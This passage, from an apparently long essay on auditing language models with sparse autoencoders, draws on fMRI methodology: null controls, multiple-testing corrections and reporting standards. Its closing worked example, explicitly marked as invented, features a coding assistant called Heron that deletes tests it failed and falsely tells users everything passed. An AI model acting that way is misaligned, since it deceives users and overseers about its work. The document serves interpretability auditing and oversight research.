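A more basic doubt is about what a good score proves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies were the original models before any training. In others, the team replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

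On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider on small models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random models with a single layer. When Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, scores fell almost to chance. Labels apparently score well as long as a token enters the model as the same vector each time, whether or not the model has learned anything about it.

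The labels for the random models may still be right. A feature labeled "the word *after*" may well respond to that word. But this doesn't show that the model had learned anything, because the pattern was already in the text.

The mathematics is simple for a single random layer. If the input is x = Dz, with only a few active entries in z, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few entries are active as before, and only their directions have changed, so an SAE can still find them. This may not be the whole explanation, because in small experiments random networks with a nonlinear step also made their inputs look sparser, even when the inputs were pure noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models. They note that in chess, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones, possibly because useful chess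 concepts don't appear as rarely and distinctly as words do.

Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and one of their measurements did show a difference. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of a feature's activity on the first token in the vocabulary, p₂ the share on the second, and so on. H is 0 if a feature responds to a single token and 2.08 if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models, H was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. However, a high H alone does not show abstraction, because the control with random token vectors also scored high.

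Gerasimov and colleagues extend the result to another model, a random GPT-2. Its features could receive good labels but rarely reappeared across SAE runs. This instability held over a wide range of matching cutoffs. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 features, so different runs may have picked different tokens.

These results matter most to an auditor when a label could describe either a word or an idea. A "deception" feature that responds only to words such as "lie" and "fake" could appear in a model without any understanding. A feature that responds to a lie told in ordinary words, but not to a quotation of the word "lie", is much better evidence that the model represents the idea of deception.

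### The dead salmon

Gerasimov and colleagues call their random GPT-2 a "dead-salmon baseline", after a brain-imaging experiment. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They then looked for voxels that were more active during the photographs than during rest.

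At a threshold of p < 0.001 per voxel, 16 of 8,064 voxels passed, several in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About 8 would pass by chance if the voxels were independent. When Bennett and colleagues applied either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a lenient threshold.

The error was common at the time. In a longer article with almost the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how many fMRI studies had used such a correction in 2008. The share was 60% to 75% in five journals, and 9 out of 42 at one conference poster session. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, which honors research that makes people laugh, then think.

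An auditor who compares 16,384 features between honest and dishonest answers, and accepts every difference with p < 0.001, should likewise expect about 16 false discoveries. Bennett and colleagues also warn against selecting voxels for their strong effect and then reporting that effect from the same data. The reported effect will be too large because the selection favours voxels where noise inflated the effect. An auditor makes the same mistake by picking the features that changed most and reporting the size of the change from the same data.

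### Null controls for a language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat any explanation of a model as a statistical estimate and test it against a model that lacks the supposed mechanism. In its demonstration, a version of the language model BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at p < 0.05, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The classifier's result is harder to correct for, because a random network still preserves some information about the words, and words carry sentiment. Researchers therefore have to compare a classifier's accuracy on a trained model with its accuracy on a random network, rather than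 with chance.

The paper suggests several controls besides random weights throughout:

- random weights in only one part of the model
- a random rotation of the activations
- shuffled labels, such as "honest" and "deceptive" assigned at random
- a copy of the model from partway through training

If the auditor runs a control B times, the p-value of the real result is

p = (1 + number of control results at least as strong) / (B + 1)

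Twenty runs are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Many of these controls take little compute because they reuse recorded activations or need only one more pass through the model. Random-weight controls take more compute when the method is an SAE, because they require training a separate SAE for each random model.

Correcting for multiple tests solved the salmon's problem completely, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that AI researchers have a deeper one, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same model equally well. More data would not show which is right. Tiles are an example, since any number of them could rebuild the same direction. They would also pass a simple comparison with a random, untrained model, because that model has no massive direction to rebuild.

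A random model is also a weak control for some claims. It cannot deceive anyone, but it also cannot write a sentence, so almost any sign of language ability would distinguish a trained model from it. For a claim about deception, a better control would be a capable model that is known not to deceive.

### Changing a feature to test its label

The closest counterpart to a multi-echo test is to change a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This can show that the feature affects behaviour, which no score based on reading text can do, but interventions can fail in other ways.

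Tiles show that an intervention can do damage that has little to do with a feature's normal role. The result also depends on what replaces the feature's activity. When Delisle and Tan repeated their ranking on GPT-2, they replaced each active feature's value with another of its typical values instead of zero. Of the 50 top-ranked features, 83% reappeared in another run, compared with 5.5% in the original ranking. The improvement was smaller in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share rose from 6% to 52%.

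Intervening on a feature that matters can also leave the model's behavior unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes earlier work in which other parts of a model compensated for the one that researchers had removed. If either of two features is enough to make a model lie, inhibiting just one will change nothing, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that it has no role. An edit can also make a feature with no role seem to matter, by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Some causal methods even produce explanations for random networks.

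A good test therefore predicts both what should change and what should not. Delisle and Tan tested subject-verb agreement this way. After a phrase such as "The key near the cabinet", the model should prefer "is" as the next word. They copied in the activity of five features from a version with "keys", which should switch the preference to "are". They then did the same from a version with "cabinets", which should change nothing. A sentence counted as a success only if both predictions were right.

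The five features came from the 50 ranked most important. With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When Delisle and Tan left the tiles out of the ranking, the success rate rose to 9%, 32% and 4%. Doubling the strength of the edit raised these rates to 49%, 73% and 47%, but the rates with the original ranking stayed at or near 0%. In Gemma-2-2B, which has fewer problems with massive activations, the success rate was about 65% with either ranking.

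These SAEs did have features for singular and plural, but tiles ranked above them, so someone who tried only the original top 50 could have concluded that there were none. The closest matches in SAEs with other seeds worked about as well, so in this case features with similar directions did have similar effects.

Grammar is easy to test this way because the right answer is always clear. But for a feature labelled "suspicion of being tested", the auditor would have to decide in advance which behaviours should change and which should not.

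### Where the burden of proof should lie

During a search, giving a dangerous feature a dull label, such as "word fragments", is worse than giving a harmless feature an alarming one. An auditor will probably investigate the alarming label and may discover the mistake, but nobody may ever look at the feature with the dull label. A high average detection score does not rule out this worse error.

People who clean brain scans treat a doubtful component as "innocent until proven guilty" and keep it. An auditor who is searching should likewise keep features with unclear labels, unstable directions or low scores, since discarding them could hide what the auditor is looking for. Letting labelling models answer "unknown", as human raters of brain components can, would also help. The less demanding repair for massive activations similarly removes tiles from the ranking but keeps them in the dictionary.

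The rule should be reversed once a feature becomes evidence for a conclusion. How strong the evidence has to be depends on the costs. Suppose that missing a real problem costs M and investigating a false alarm costs F. If p is the probability that the problem is real, investigating is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a problem is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating is a 5% chance of a problem, so even a weak lead is worth a closer look. Dropping a concern takes much stronger evidence. An auditor who does so because a feature was inactive should be at least 95% sure that there is no problem. A plausible label with a good detection score is far from enough to justify that confidence.

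The two rules can work together if the search and the test use different data. Bennett and colleagues allow this exception in brain imaging. A researcher may use a lenient threshold to choose a region and then test that region in an independent set of scans. An auditor could likewise choose features freely on one set of conversations, write down what each label predicts, and test those predictions on conversations that weren't used to choose the features.

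## How did brain imaging turn these practices into standards?

Brain researchers standardised ICA partly by writing guidelines on what a paper should report, and partly by building software with some of the choices already made. The guidelines don't set a number of components or a stability cutoff, but software and shared datasets often set such values by default.

### What fMRI papers left out

*Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* (Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues, 2008) lists the details that other researchers would need to repeat a study. *Most brain imaging papers fail to provide enough methodological detail* (Jarrett, 2012) describes a survey, done a few years after the guidelines, of how much fMRI papers reported. Joshua Carp, a graduate student at the University of Michigan, randomly sampled 241 articles published in 68 journals between 2007 and 2011, and checked the articles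 and their supplements for up to 179 methodological decisions.

Over a third of the studies did not describe the number, length and spacing of their trials. Fewer than half reported how many people were excluded. Only 21.6% gave their criteria for rejecting data because of head movement. Although 59% reported a formal correction for multiple tests, only about 40% of all the studies identified which correction they used.

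Carp also counted 207 different combinations of analysis techniques, almost as many as there were papers. This makes the gaps more serious, because a reader can't fill in a missing step by assuming the researchers used the usual method. With so many options, researchers can also try several analyses and publish the most favourable one. Carp had no evidence that they did this, and attributed the poor reporting to the norms of the field, not to dishonesty.

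### What COBIDAS requires of an ICA study

In June 2014 the Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM), a professional society, set up a committee to write fuller guidelines. The committee's report, *Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing in Neuroimaging using MRI* (Nichols, Das and colleagues, 2016), lists more than 100 items, from recruiting volunteers to sharing data. Researchers call it COBIDAS, after the committee's initials. OHBM's members approved it in May 2016 with 96% of the vote.

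OHBM started work on a counterpart for EEG and MEG in 2017. Andreas Keil and colleagues had published a checklist for those methods in 2014. It is available as *Which methodological details should I report in an EEG/MEG manuscript?* from FieldTrip, a program for analysing such recordings. All three guidelines require researchers to describe the ICA algorithm. The table compares their other main requirements for ICA.

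| | COBIDAS for MRI | EEG and MEG checklist of 2014 | COBIDAS for EEG and MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of components | the number, or the algorithm that estimated it; how many the researchers analysed, and why | how many they removed or kept for each person | how many ICA returned |
| Repeated runs | how they combined multiple runs, if they did | – | – |
| Labels | how they sorted the components, and in detail how they chose the ones to analyse | what information they used to interpret and group components | how they identified components that did not come from the brain |

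The main text of the MRI guideline adds that researchers should explain how they chose the number of components, which Nichols and colleagues call crucial. It also covers any rescaling of the data or components, since this can change the result.

The item on repeated runs is ambiguous. Elsewhere in the document, a "run" is a continuous period of scanning, so the item could be about combining several scans of one person. But in the document's description of a typical GIFT analysis, which uses Icasso to choose the best of 10 runs, a run is one repetition of ICA. On either reading, the item doesn't require anyone to repeat ICA or report a stability score.

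Suppose a paper states that the researchers ran spatial ICA with Infomax on rescaled data and extracted 20 components because that is the usual number, and that they combined 20 repetitions with Icasso and analysed the eight components whose maps correlated above 0.4 with published templates. This would cover the ICA items, but a reader still wouldn't know how stable the eight components were, whether the repetitions changed the data or only the starting point, or whether the same networks appeared with 30 components. A study that ran ICA only once could also cover these items.

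Nichols and colleagues class all the ICA items in the MRI checklist as mandatory and consider a paper incomplete without this information. But they do not want the lists to become "absolute, inflexible requirements for publication", so journals and reviewers have to decide how strictly to apply them.

### Whether researchers followed the guidelines

The best evidence on compliance concerns the 2008 checklist. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies*, a systematic review, used an 83-item version to assess 100 papers that six leading journals published in 2010 and 2011. The median paper reported 51% of the items, and the best reported 78%. Each of 13 items appeared in fewer than a fifth of the papers.

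The review did not include papers from before 2008, so it can't show whether the checklist helped, only that publishing it was not enough, even for papers in leading journals. Carp's survey and this review both cover papers from before COBIDAS, so neither tests whether the newer guidelines worked better.

Reporting was worst for negative findings. None of the 100 papers gave the observed effect size when a result was not significant, so a reader couldn't tell whether a study had measured an effect close to zero or had been too noisy to detect a large one. An audit that reports finding no deception feature leaves the same ambiguity if it gives no recovery rate.

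Reporting guidelines have a better record in medicine. According to *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, many medical journals adopted them for clinical trials and other kinds of study, and such guidelines can significantly improve reporting. A journal has more power to enforce guidelines than a professional society because it can refuse a paper. At least one psychiatry journal, JAACAP, has produced its own short version of COBIDAS, *Key Variables Extracted from the Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing*.

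### Seventy teams and one dataset

Better reporting lets readers see why two studies disagree, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) measured this disagreement most clearly in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*. They gave 70 teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a certain brain region rose with the size of the possible gain, and answered yes or no to each. The teams could start from the raw scans or from a version the organisers had prepared with fMRIPrep, a standard program for this purpose.

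For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams answered yes, while for each of three others only 6% did. Teams disagreed more on the remaining five, for which between about 20% and 37% answered yes. *The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary on fMRI, lists most of these figures.

If a share p of the teams answers yes, two teams picked at random disagree with a probability of about

2p(1 − p)

The probability that two teams disagree is 47% for the most contentious hypothesis, where p is 0.37. Adding up the probabilities for all nine hypotheses gives 2.6, so two typical teams would disagree on two or three of them.

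No two teams had analysed the data in the same way. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues linked the differences in results to factors including the software, the method of correcting for multiple tests, and the smoothness of the statistical maps. They detected no significant effect from using the prepared scans, so standardising the early steps was apparently not enough to make the results agree.

Some of the disagreement arose only when teams applied a threshold to their maps. Teams whose maps had been highly correlated before this step could still reach different conclusions. If the threshold is 3.1, for example, a team whose map peaks at 3.2 in the region answers yes and a team whose map peaks at 3.0 answers no, although their evidence is nearly the same. *The Failure of Blobology* likewise names the yes-or-no format as one source of the divergence. This is a fair objection to treating the 70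 teams' findings as entirely different. But published papers usually draw yes-or-no conclusions, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell how close the result was to the threshold.

The organisers also ran prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the results. Traders, even those who had worked with the data themselves, overestimated how many significant findings the teams would report. Expert intuition was therefore a poor substitute for running more than one analysis. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend that researchers share their complete workflows and report several analyses of the same data.

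The hypotheses concerned responses to a task in regions chosen in advance, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ICA results vary between teams. ICA results might vary more, because the analyst also has to choose a model order and decide which components to interpret.

How much groups disagree also depends on the question. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a method that uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. At least 80% of the 38 groups agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about one of the datasets.

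### Defaults and shared pipelines

Unlike a checklist, which researchers must choose to use, a program's default settings apply unless someone changes them. Nichols and colleagues provide short descriptions of typical analyses in GIFT and MELODIC to show authors how much detail to give. Two of the GIFT descriptions include Icasso with 10 runs. Most of the MELODIC descriptions include automatic selection of the model order, but none mentions repeating ICA. Two researchers could therefore both follow common practice for their software, but only one would have tested stability.

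Software has also spread automatic labelling. Griffanti and colleagues report that GIFT includes a tool for classifying components, based on work by Sochat and colleagues. That classifier did worse on scans from a different type of scanner, so a user who relies on it should still inspect some components. EEGLAB, the most widely used free program for EEG, comes with ICLabel. EEGLAB's official tutorial, SCCN's *Independent Component Analysis for artifact removal*, describes ICA as a way to subtract blinks and muscle activity without discarding the affected stretches of the recording. It also covers how to improve a decomposition and what to do with a poor one.

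Large projects go further by making the choices before they release the data. The Human Connectome Project and UK Biobank, a health study that is scanning tens of thousands of people, both use FIX as their standard method for removing artifacts. Researchers who use the cleaned scans all work from the same labels, which makes their results easier to compare but also means they share any mistakes. If FIX removes a real signal from the released scans, researchers in many separate studies could all conclude that the signal is absent.

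Labs that adopt the same tool may still need different settings. When Pavlovich and colleagues applied FIX to the Brain Genomics Superstruct Project, they first labelled the components of 40 people by hand and tested a range of thresholds. They chose a threshold of 40, which kept 91.7% of the signal and removed 89% of the artifacts. In the stroke study described earlier, the same threshold kept only 83.6% of the signal. Knowing only that both studies used FIX, a reader could not have predicted this difference, so the useful part of the standard is labelling some local data and testing the threshold on it.

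### Practices that researchers dropped

fMRIPrep once had an option to run ICA-AROMA, so a user could remove motion artifacts by changing one setting. The developers took the option out in version 23.1, released in 2023, and users who want it now run ICA-AROMA separately. The change is not evidence that the method works badly, and Pavlovich and colleagues still included it in their 2025 comparison. But it does show how much a practice can depend on one group of programmers. Two studies that both "used fMRIPrep" may have had different cleaning options available, which is a good reason for COBIDAS to require version numbers.

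New scanners can also make a tool less suitable. ICA-AROMA's developers trained it on scans that recorded one slice of the brain at a time. Pavlovich and colleagues did not apply it to scans from the Human Connectome Project because that project's scanner records several slices at once.

Using PCA to reduce the data before ICA remains routine in fMRI, but some EEG researchers now advise avoiding this step, or at least testing its effect on each dataset. When they tested it on 72-channel recordings, discarding even 1% of the variance made the components less stable and less like the field of a single source in the brain. Users of fMRI have a stronger reason to reduce the data because they have so many images. A rule requiring PCA before every use of ICA would therefore have harmed EEG analysis.

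### Can a standard preserve a poor method?

That example supports the objection that standards can keep a poor method in use after better ones appear. Model order is another case. The default criteria in MELODIC and GIFT selected far more components than Majeed and Avison needed to recover the expected areas in their monkey scans. If journals had required those criteria, researchers would have had to report the larger numbers, and a new method such as bootstrap stability would have been harder to publish.

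The COBIDAS reporting guidelines let researchers choose any number of ICA components, provided that they report the number and explain the choice. Nichols and colleagues deliberately avoid recommending particular preprocessing practices because studies vary so much. They do recommend specific practices for the standard analysis of task scans, where they consider the methods mature, but they describe ICA methods as less consolidated.

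This mostly answers the objection, though a checklist can still influence which methods people use. Nichols and colleagues write that departures from their recommendations may need an explanation, which makes an unfamiliar method slightly harder to publish. A checklist can also draw attention away from whatever it omits. Researchers who have completed every ICA item may reasonably think they have done enough, even if they never looked at a stability score.

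More seriously, a reporting rule can't exclude a bad analysis. Someone who runs ICA once, picks the most interesting component and says so has complied. Requiring a minimum test would prevent this without prescribing a method. For example, a journal could require evidence that a component returns in resampled data, and let researchers choose between Icasso, RAICAR and something newer. The test could still become outdated, so whoever sets it would need a way to revise it. OHBM has planned for revisions to its EEG and MEG guideline by maintaining it online in numbered versions and inviting readers to comment.

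## What would an audit that followed these practices involve?

The following audit is invented, and so are its results, but the calculations and the cited studies are real.

A company is about to release Heron, a coding assistant. In testing, Heron sometimes deletes a test that its code has failed and tells the user that everything passed. An auditor trains an SAE on one of Heron's middle layers and finds a feature, labelled "hiding a mistake", that is active in many of these false reports. The auditor would like to report two findings:

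- Positive: this feature tracks concealment, and it drove the false reports.
- Negative: when Heron recommended a sponsor's products to shoppers, no feature for concealment was active.

### Fixing the claim and the settings

Before going further, the auditor writes down the claims, the layer, the dictionary sizes, the sparsity level, the training text and the results that would count as failure. The auditor also writes down the matching rule, under which two features match if their decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 and at least half of the tokens that activate either one activate both. The second condition is needed because retrained SAEs can learn similar directions and still activate on different tokens.

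*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much freedom an analyst has without such a plan. Mahale ran one tool on GPT-2 with 15,840 combinations of published settings to find circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that carry out a task. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the mechanism mainly in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones. Fixing the most influential setting reduced the disagreement only to 59%, so a plan has to fix more than one setting.

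Mahale studied only one model on one task and did not study SAEs, so the 73% is weak evidence about Heron. But an auditor who chooses the settings after seeing the results could probably support contradictory claims too.

### Thirty dictionaries

The plan calls for 30 SAEs:

- 21 with 16,384 features, of which one is the reference and 20 are reruns, each with its own seed and its own sample of text
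- two with 4,096 features and two with 65,536
- two trained on copies of Heron with random weights
- one with random directions that training cannot change
- two for a test with planted concepts

The auditor checks that the reruns really start from different dictionaries, since a shared start can make them agree without any convergence.

In the small dictionaries, the feature closest to "hiding a mistake" responds to all mistakes, hidden or not. In the large ones, the concept is split into two features, one for code and one for ordinary prose. The auditor reports all three versions.

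### Searching 16,384 features

The auditor found the feature by comparing every feature's activity between 30 conversations with a false report and 30 with an honest one. If no feature were related to honesty, and the features varied independently, the strongest correlation with honesty among the 16,384 features would still typically be about 0.50, ignoring sign. With 600 conversations, it would be about 0.17.

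Heron's feature correlated at 0.58, which is not much higher than chance could produce. The auditor therefore tests it on 60 new conversations. The correlation is now 0.49, above the 0.25 needed for significance at the 5% level when only one feature is tested. A drop like this is normal, because the search favoured features whose correlations had been raised by chance.

An auditor who wants to keep many features can instead limit the share of false discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for features related to whether a film review was positive. The method gives each feature a fake copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the answer. W measures how much more useful the real feature is than its copy. The analyst then picks the lowest threshold t for which

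(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Of the 512 features tested, 129 passed, and at most about 13 of those should be false positives. That limit depends on how well the copies imitate the real features, and Enkhbayar built the copies from a Gaussian model, which fits poorly when a feature is zero most of the time. The 512 were the most active features in a dictionary of 32,768, so the search left out the rarely active ones that an auditor may need most.

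Chance can also produce matches between two dictionaries. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar give the formula for brain components, and it works for features as well. If q is the probability that one random direction passes the cutoff, the probability that at least one of F directions passes is

1 − (1 − q)^F

The result depends on the effective dimension, which is smaller than the length of the activation list if the features are concentrated in part of the space.

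| Effective dimension | Typical best cosine among 16,384 random directions | Chance of a match at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.06 | practically zero |
| 50 | 0.52 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 97% |

Heron's activation lists have 4,096 numbers, so a cutoff of 0.7 is strict unless the features share a large mean. The auditor subtracts the mean before comparing the features.

### How often the feature came back

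"Hiding a mistake" has a match in all 20 reruns. That doesn't prove a reappearance rate of 100%, because a feature with a rate of 90% would also return 20 times out of 20 about 12% of the time. The lower limit, with 95% confidence, is the rate at which a perfect record would have a probability of only 5%:

rate = 0.05^(1/n)

| Reruns, all with a match | Lower limit on the reappearance rate |
|---|---|
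| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

If the feature had returned in 18 of the 20, the limit would be 0.72. These limits apply only to SAEs trained in the same way, and they do not indicate whether the label is right.

A related feature, "leaving out bad news", returns in only 6 of the 20 reruns, which puts its rate between 12% and 54%. Other features seem to cover the same activity when it is missing, so the auditor tests the subspace spanned by this feature and its two closest relatives. Gerasimov and colleagues use a suitable measure:

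overlap = ‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

X holds the three features from one run, and P projects them onto the subspace from another run. An overlap of 1 means the other run's subspace contains all three.

The average overlap is 0.90, compared with 0.30 when the auditor repeats the procedure with three unstable features picked at random. The auditor can therefore report how active this subspace is as a whole, but can't claim that Heron has a separate feature for leaving out bad news.

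### Controls

The auditor repeats the search on the two copies of Heron with random weights, because good labels and some correlations can come from the text alone. The best features from these copies correlate with false reports at no more than 0.21 in the new conversations, below the 0.25 needed for significance.

The SAE with fixed random directions is a harder test. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real models in three restricted ways. They fixed the features' directions at random values, fixed the patterns that activate the features at random values, or kept the directions close to a random start. The restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as normal ones on automatic interpretation (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

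The best feature in Heron's crippled SAE correlates with the false reports at 0.41 in the new conversations, not far below the trained SAE's 0.49. The trained SAE's correlation is therefore weak evidence that it found a meaningful unit. The reruns are better evidence, since SAEs with different random directions would not keep producing the same unit.

### Labels from people who don't know the question

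Three raters each label 40 features from excerpts of text. One feature is "hiding a mistake", and the other 39 are active about as often. Nobody tells the raters that the audit is about concealment. Another person, who doesn't know which feature is under suspicion, then picks the label closest to "concealment" from each rater's list.

If the labels were uninformative, this person would pick the right feature with a probability of 1/40 per rater. The probability of doing so for at least two of the three raters would be

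3 × (1/40)² × (39/40) + (1/40)³ ≈ 0.002

The person picks the right feature for two raters but not for the third, who had labelled it "error messages and apologies". That label gives the auditor a rival explanation to test. The feature is active in 41 of 50 new conversations where Heron hides a mistake, and in 8 of 50 where Heron admits one. So the feature mostly tracks concealment, though mistakes alone sometimes activate it.

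### Turning the feature down

For the causal claim, the plan predicts that when the auditor inhibits the feature, Heron will report honestly in at least 75% of conversations and solve as many coding tasks as before.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, derived how many trials such a claim needs. If the true rate is μ, the claimed minimum is τ and the acceptable risk of a false claim is α, any procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim needs on average at least

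ln(1/α) / D, where D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With α at 5% and τ at 75%, an auditor needs about 100 trials if the true rate is 85%, but about 2,760 if it is 77%. An auditor can therefore confirm a modest claim with far fewer trials.

Small samples are especially risky when the auditor tries many candidates and reports the best. In tests on GPT-2 and similar models, He and colleagues found that using 100 prompts this way led to accepting a narrowly false claim 38% of the time. Their own procedure confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, so such guarantees are practical at that scale.

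The auditor runs the same 200 situations under each condition:

| Condition | Honest reports | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No inhibition | 40% | 62% |
| Feature inhibited | 85% | 61% |
| Random features inhibited (average of 20) | 43% | 61% |
| Matching features from five reruns | 79–87% | 60–62% |

The increase from 40% to 85% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Both predictions hold, and the matching features have similar effects. But "drove the behaviour" is still too strong, because Heron made false reports in 15% of the conversations in which the feature was inhibited. The auditor instead writes that the feature contributes to most of the false reports and that Heron can also make them without it.

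### Planted concepts for the negative finding

For the shopping conversations, the auditor searches one dictionary with 16,384 features and one with 65,536. No feature for concealment is active in any of the 500 conversations. The value of this result depends on how often the same search finds a concept that is present.

SAEs can miss many features. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on artificial data, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, while three other types recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others at most 9%, and nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occurred only together with others. None recovered the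 full dictionary of features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect.

To measure the detection rate for Heron, a colleague plants 30 concepts, half common and half rare, by adding known directions to the activations for some of the training text and some of the shopping conversations. The colleague trains an SAE of each size on the altered activations, and the auditor searches them without knowing which conversations contain a planted concept.

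The auditor finds 27 of the 30. The detection rate is therefore 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 98%. If the auditor had thought there was a 30% chance that Heron represented concealment in these conversations, the formula used earlier for a missing deception feature gives the chance that remains:

| Detection rate | Remaining chance |
|---|---|
| 98% | 1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 73% | 10% |

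All three misses were rare concepts. The detection rate for rare concepts was 12 out of 15, or 80%, with an interval from 52% to 96%. These figures are more relevant because concealment is probably rare in shopping conversations. If the detection rate is 52%, the remaining chance is 17%.

The auditor also has to test the search. Chanin checked SAE benchmarks by including SAEs with random weights and a perfect SAE that returned the true features. The auditor similarly runs the search on an SAE with random weights, where it finds 3 of the 30 planted concepts, and on a perfect list of when each concept was active, where it finds all 30. The search works, so the dictionaries caused the three misses.

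The search would probably still find learned concepts less often than planted ones, because a planted direction is simpler than anything a model learns. A real representation of concealment might spread over several directions, or a more specific feature might absorb it. The auditor reports that "no feature for concealment was active, in a search that found 12 of 15 rare planted concepts".

### What it would cost

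Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a common data-centre chip, to train an SAE on 500 million tokens. Their dictionaries were more than four times as large as most of Heron's. At that rate, training 30 SAEs would take about 360 hours on one chip, or under two days on eight.

Longer training takes more computing time. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to train an SAE with about 131,000 features on 4,096 tokens. At that rate, training on 8 billion tokens, as they did for most sizes, would take about 24 hours, and training 30 such SAEs would occupy the eight chips for a month.

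Stored activations can also take up a lot of space. One layer of Gemma 2 9B produces about 100 tebibytes of them for 8 billion tokens. But Lieberum and colleagues estimate that keeping them for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again, so the reruns should draw their samples from one stored pool.

Gemma Scope has more than 2,000 SAEs, counting every sparsity level. Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that producing them took about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B. Thirty SAEs that each needed the average amount would take about 0.2% of that training compute.

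| Step | Cost for Heron | What a developer would have to supply for a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim and settings | staff time | basic facts about the model's layers |
| Train 25 dictionaries | 300 chip-hours | activations |
| Measure reappearance and subspaces | little computing | the dictionaries, and activity on shared text |
| Train three control dictionaries | 36 chip-hours | activations, including some from a copy with random weights |
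| Label features blind | about 20 hours, at 10 minutes per label | excerpts of text for each feature |
| Inhibit features | 5,400 conversations | a way to change activations during a conversation |
| Plant concepts | 24 chip-hours | activations |

On an open model, an outside auditor can do all of this without the developer, and public SAEs can replace some of the training. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. At four layers of each model, an auditor can compare four dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. The collection includes extra seeds for only one combination of size and sparsity, so checking most claims that a feature reappears would require training new SAEs. Training of the SAEs for the chat models started from those for the base models, so agreement between the two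 is not agreement between independent runs.

If the model is closed, an outside auditor could still write the plan, recruit the raters, choose the planted concepts and check the arithmetic. The developer would have to run the rest of the audit, or let the auditor run it on the developer's computers.

### Is repeated training too expensive at the frontier?

The biggest models need larger dictionaries. Training an SAE takes roughly 12dF operations per token, where d is the length of the activation list and F is the number of features, which agrees with the Gemma Scope timing. If a frontier model has a d of 16,000 and the auditor wants a million features and uses 8 billion tokens, one SAE takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations and 30 SAEs take about 4.6 × 10²². That is around 15% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and less than Gemma Scope took.

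The model also has to process the text. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, collecting activations for 8 billion tokens would take about 0.03% of the original training compute. Large developers can work at this scale. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion SAE parameters.

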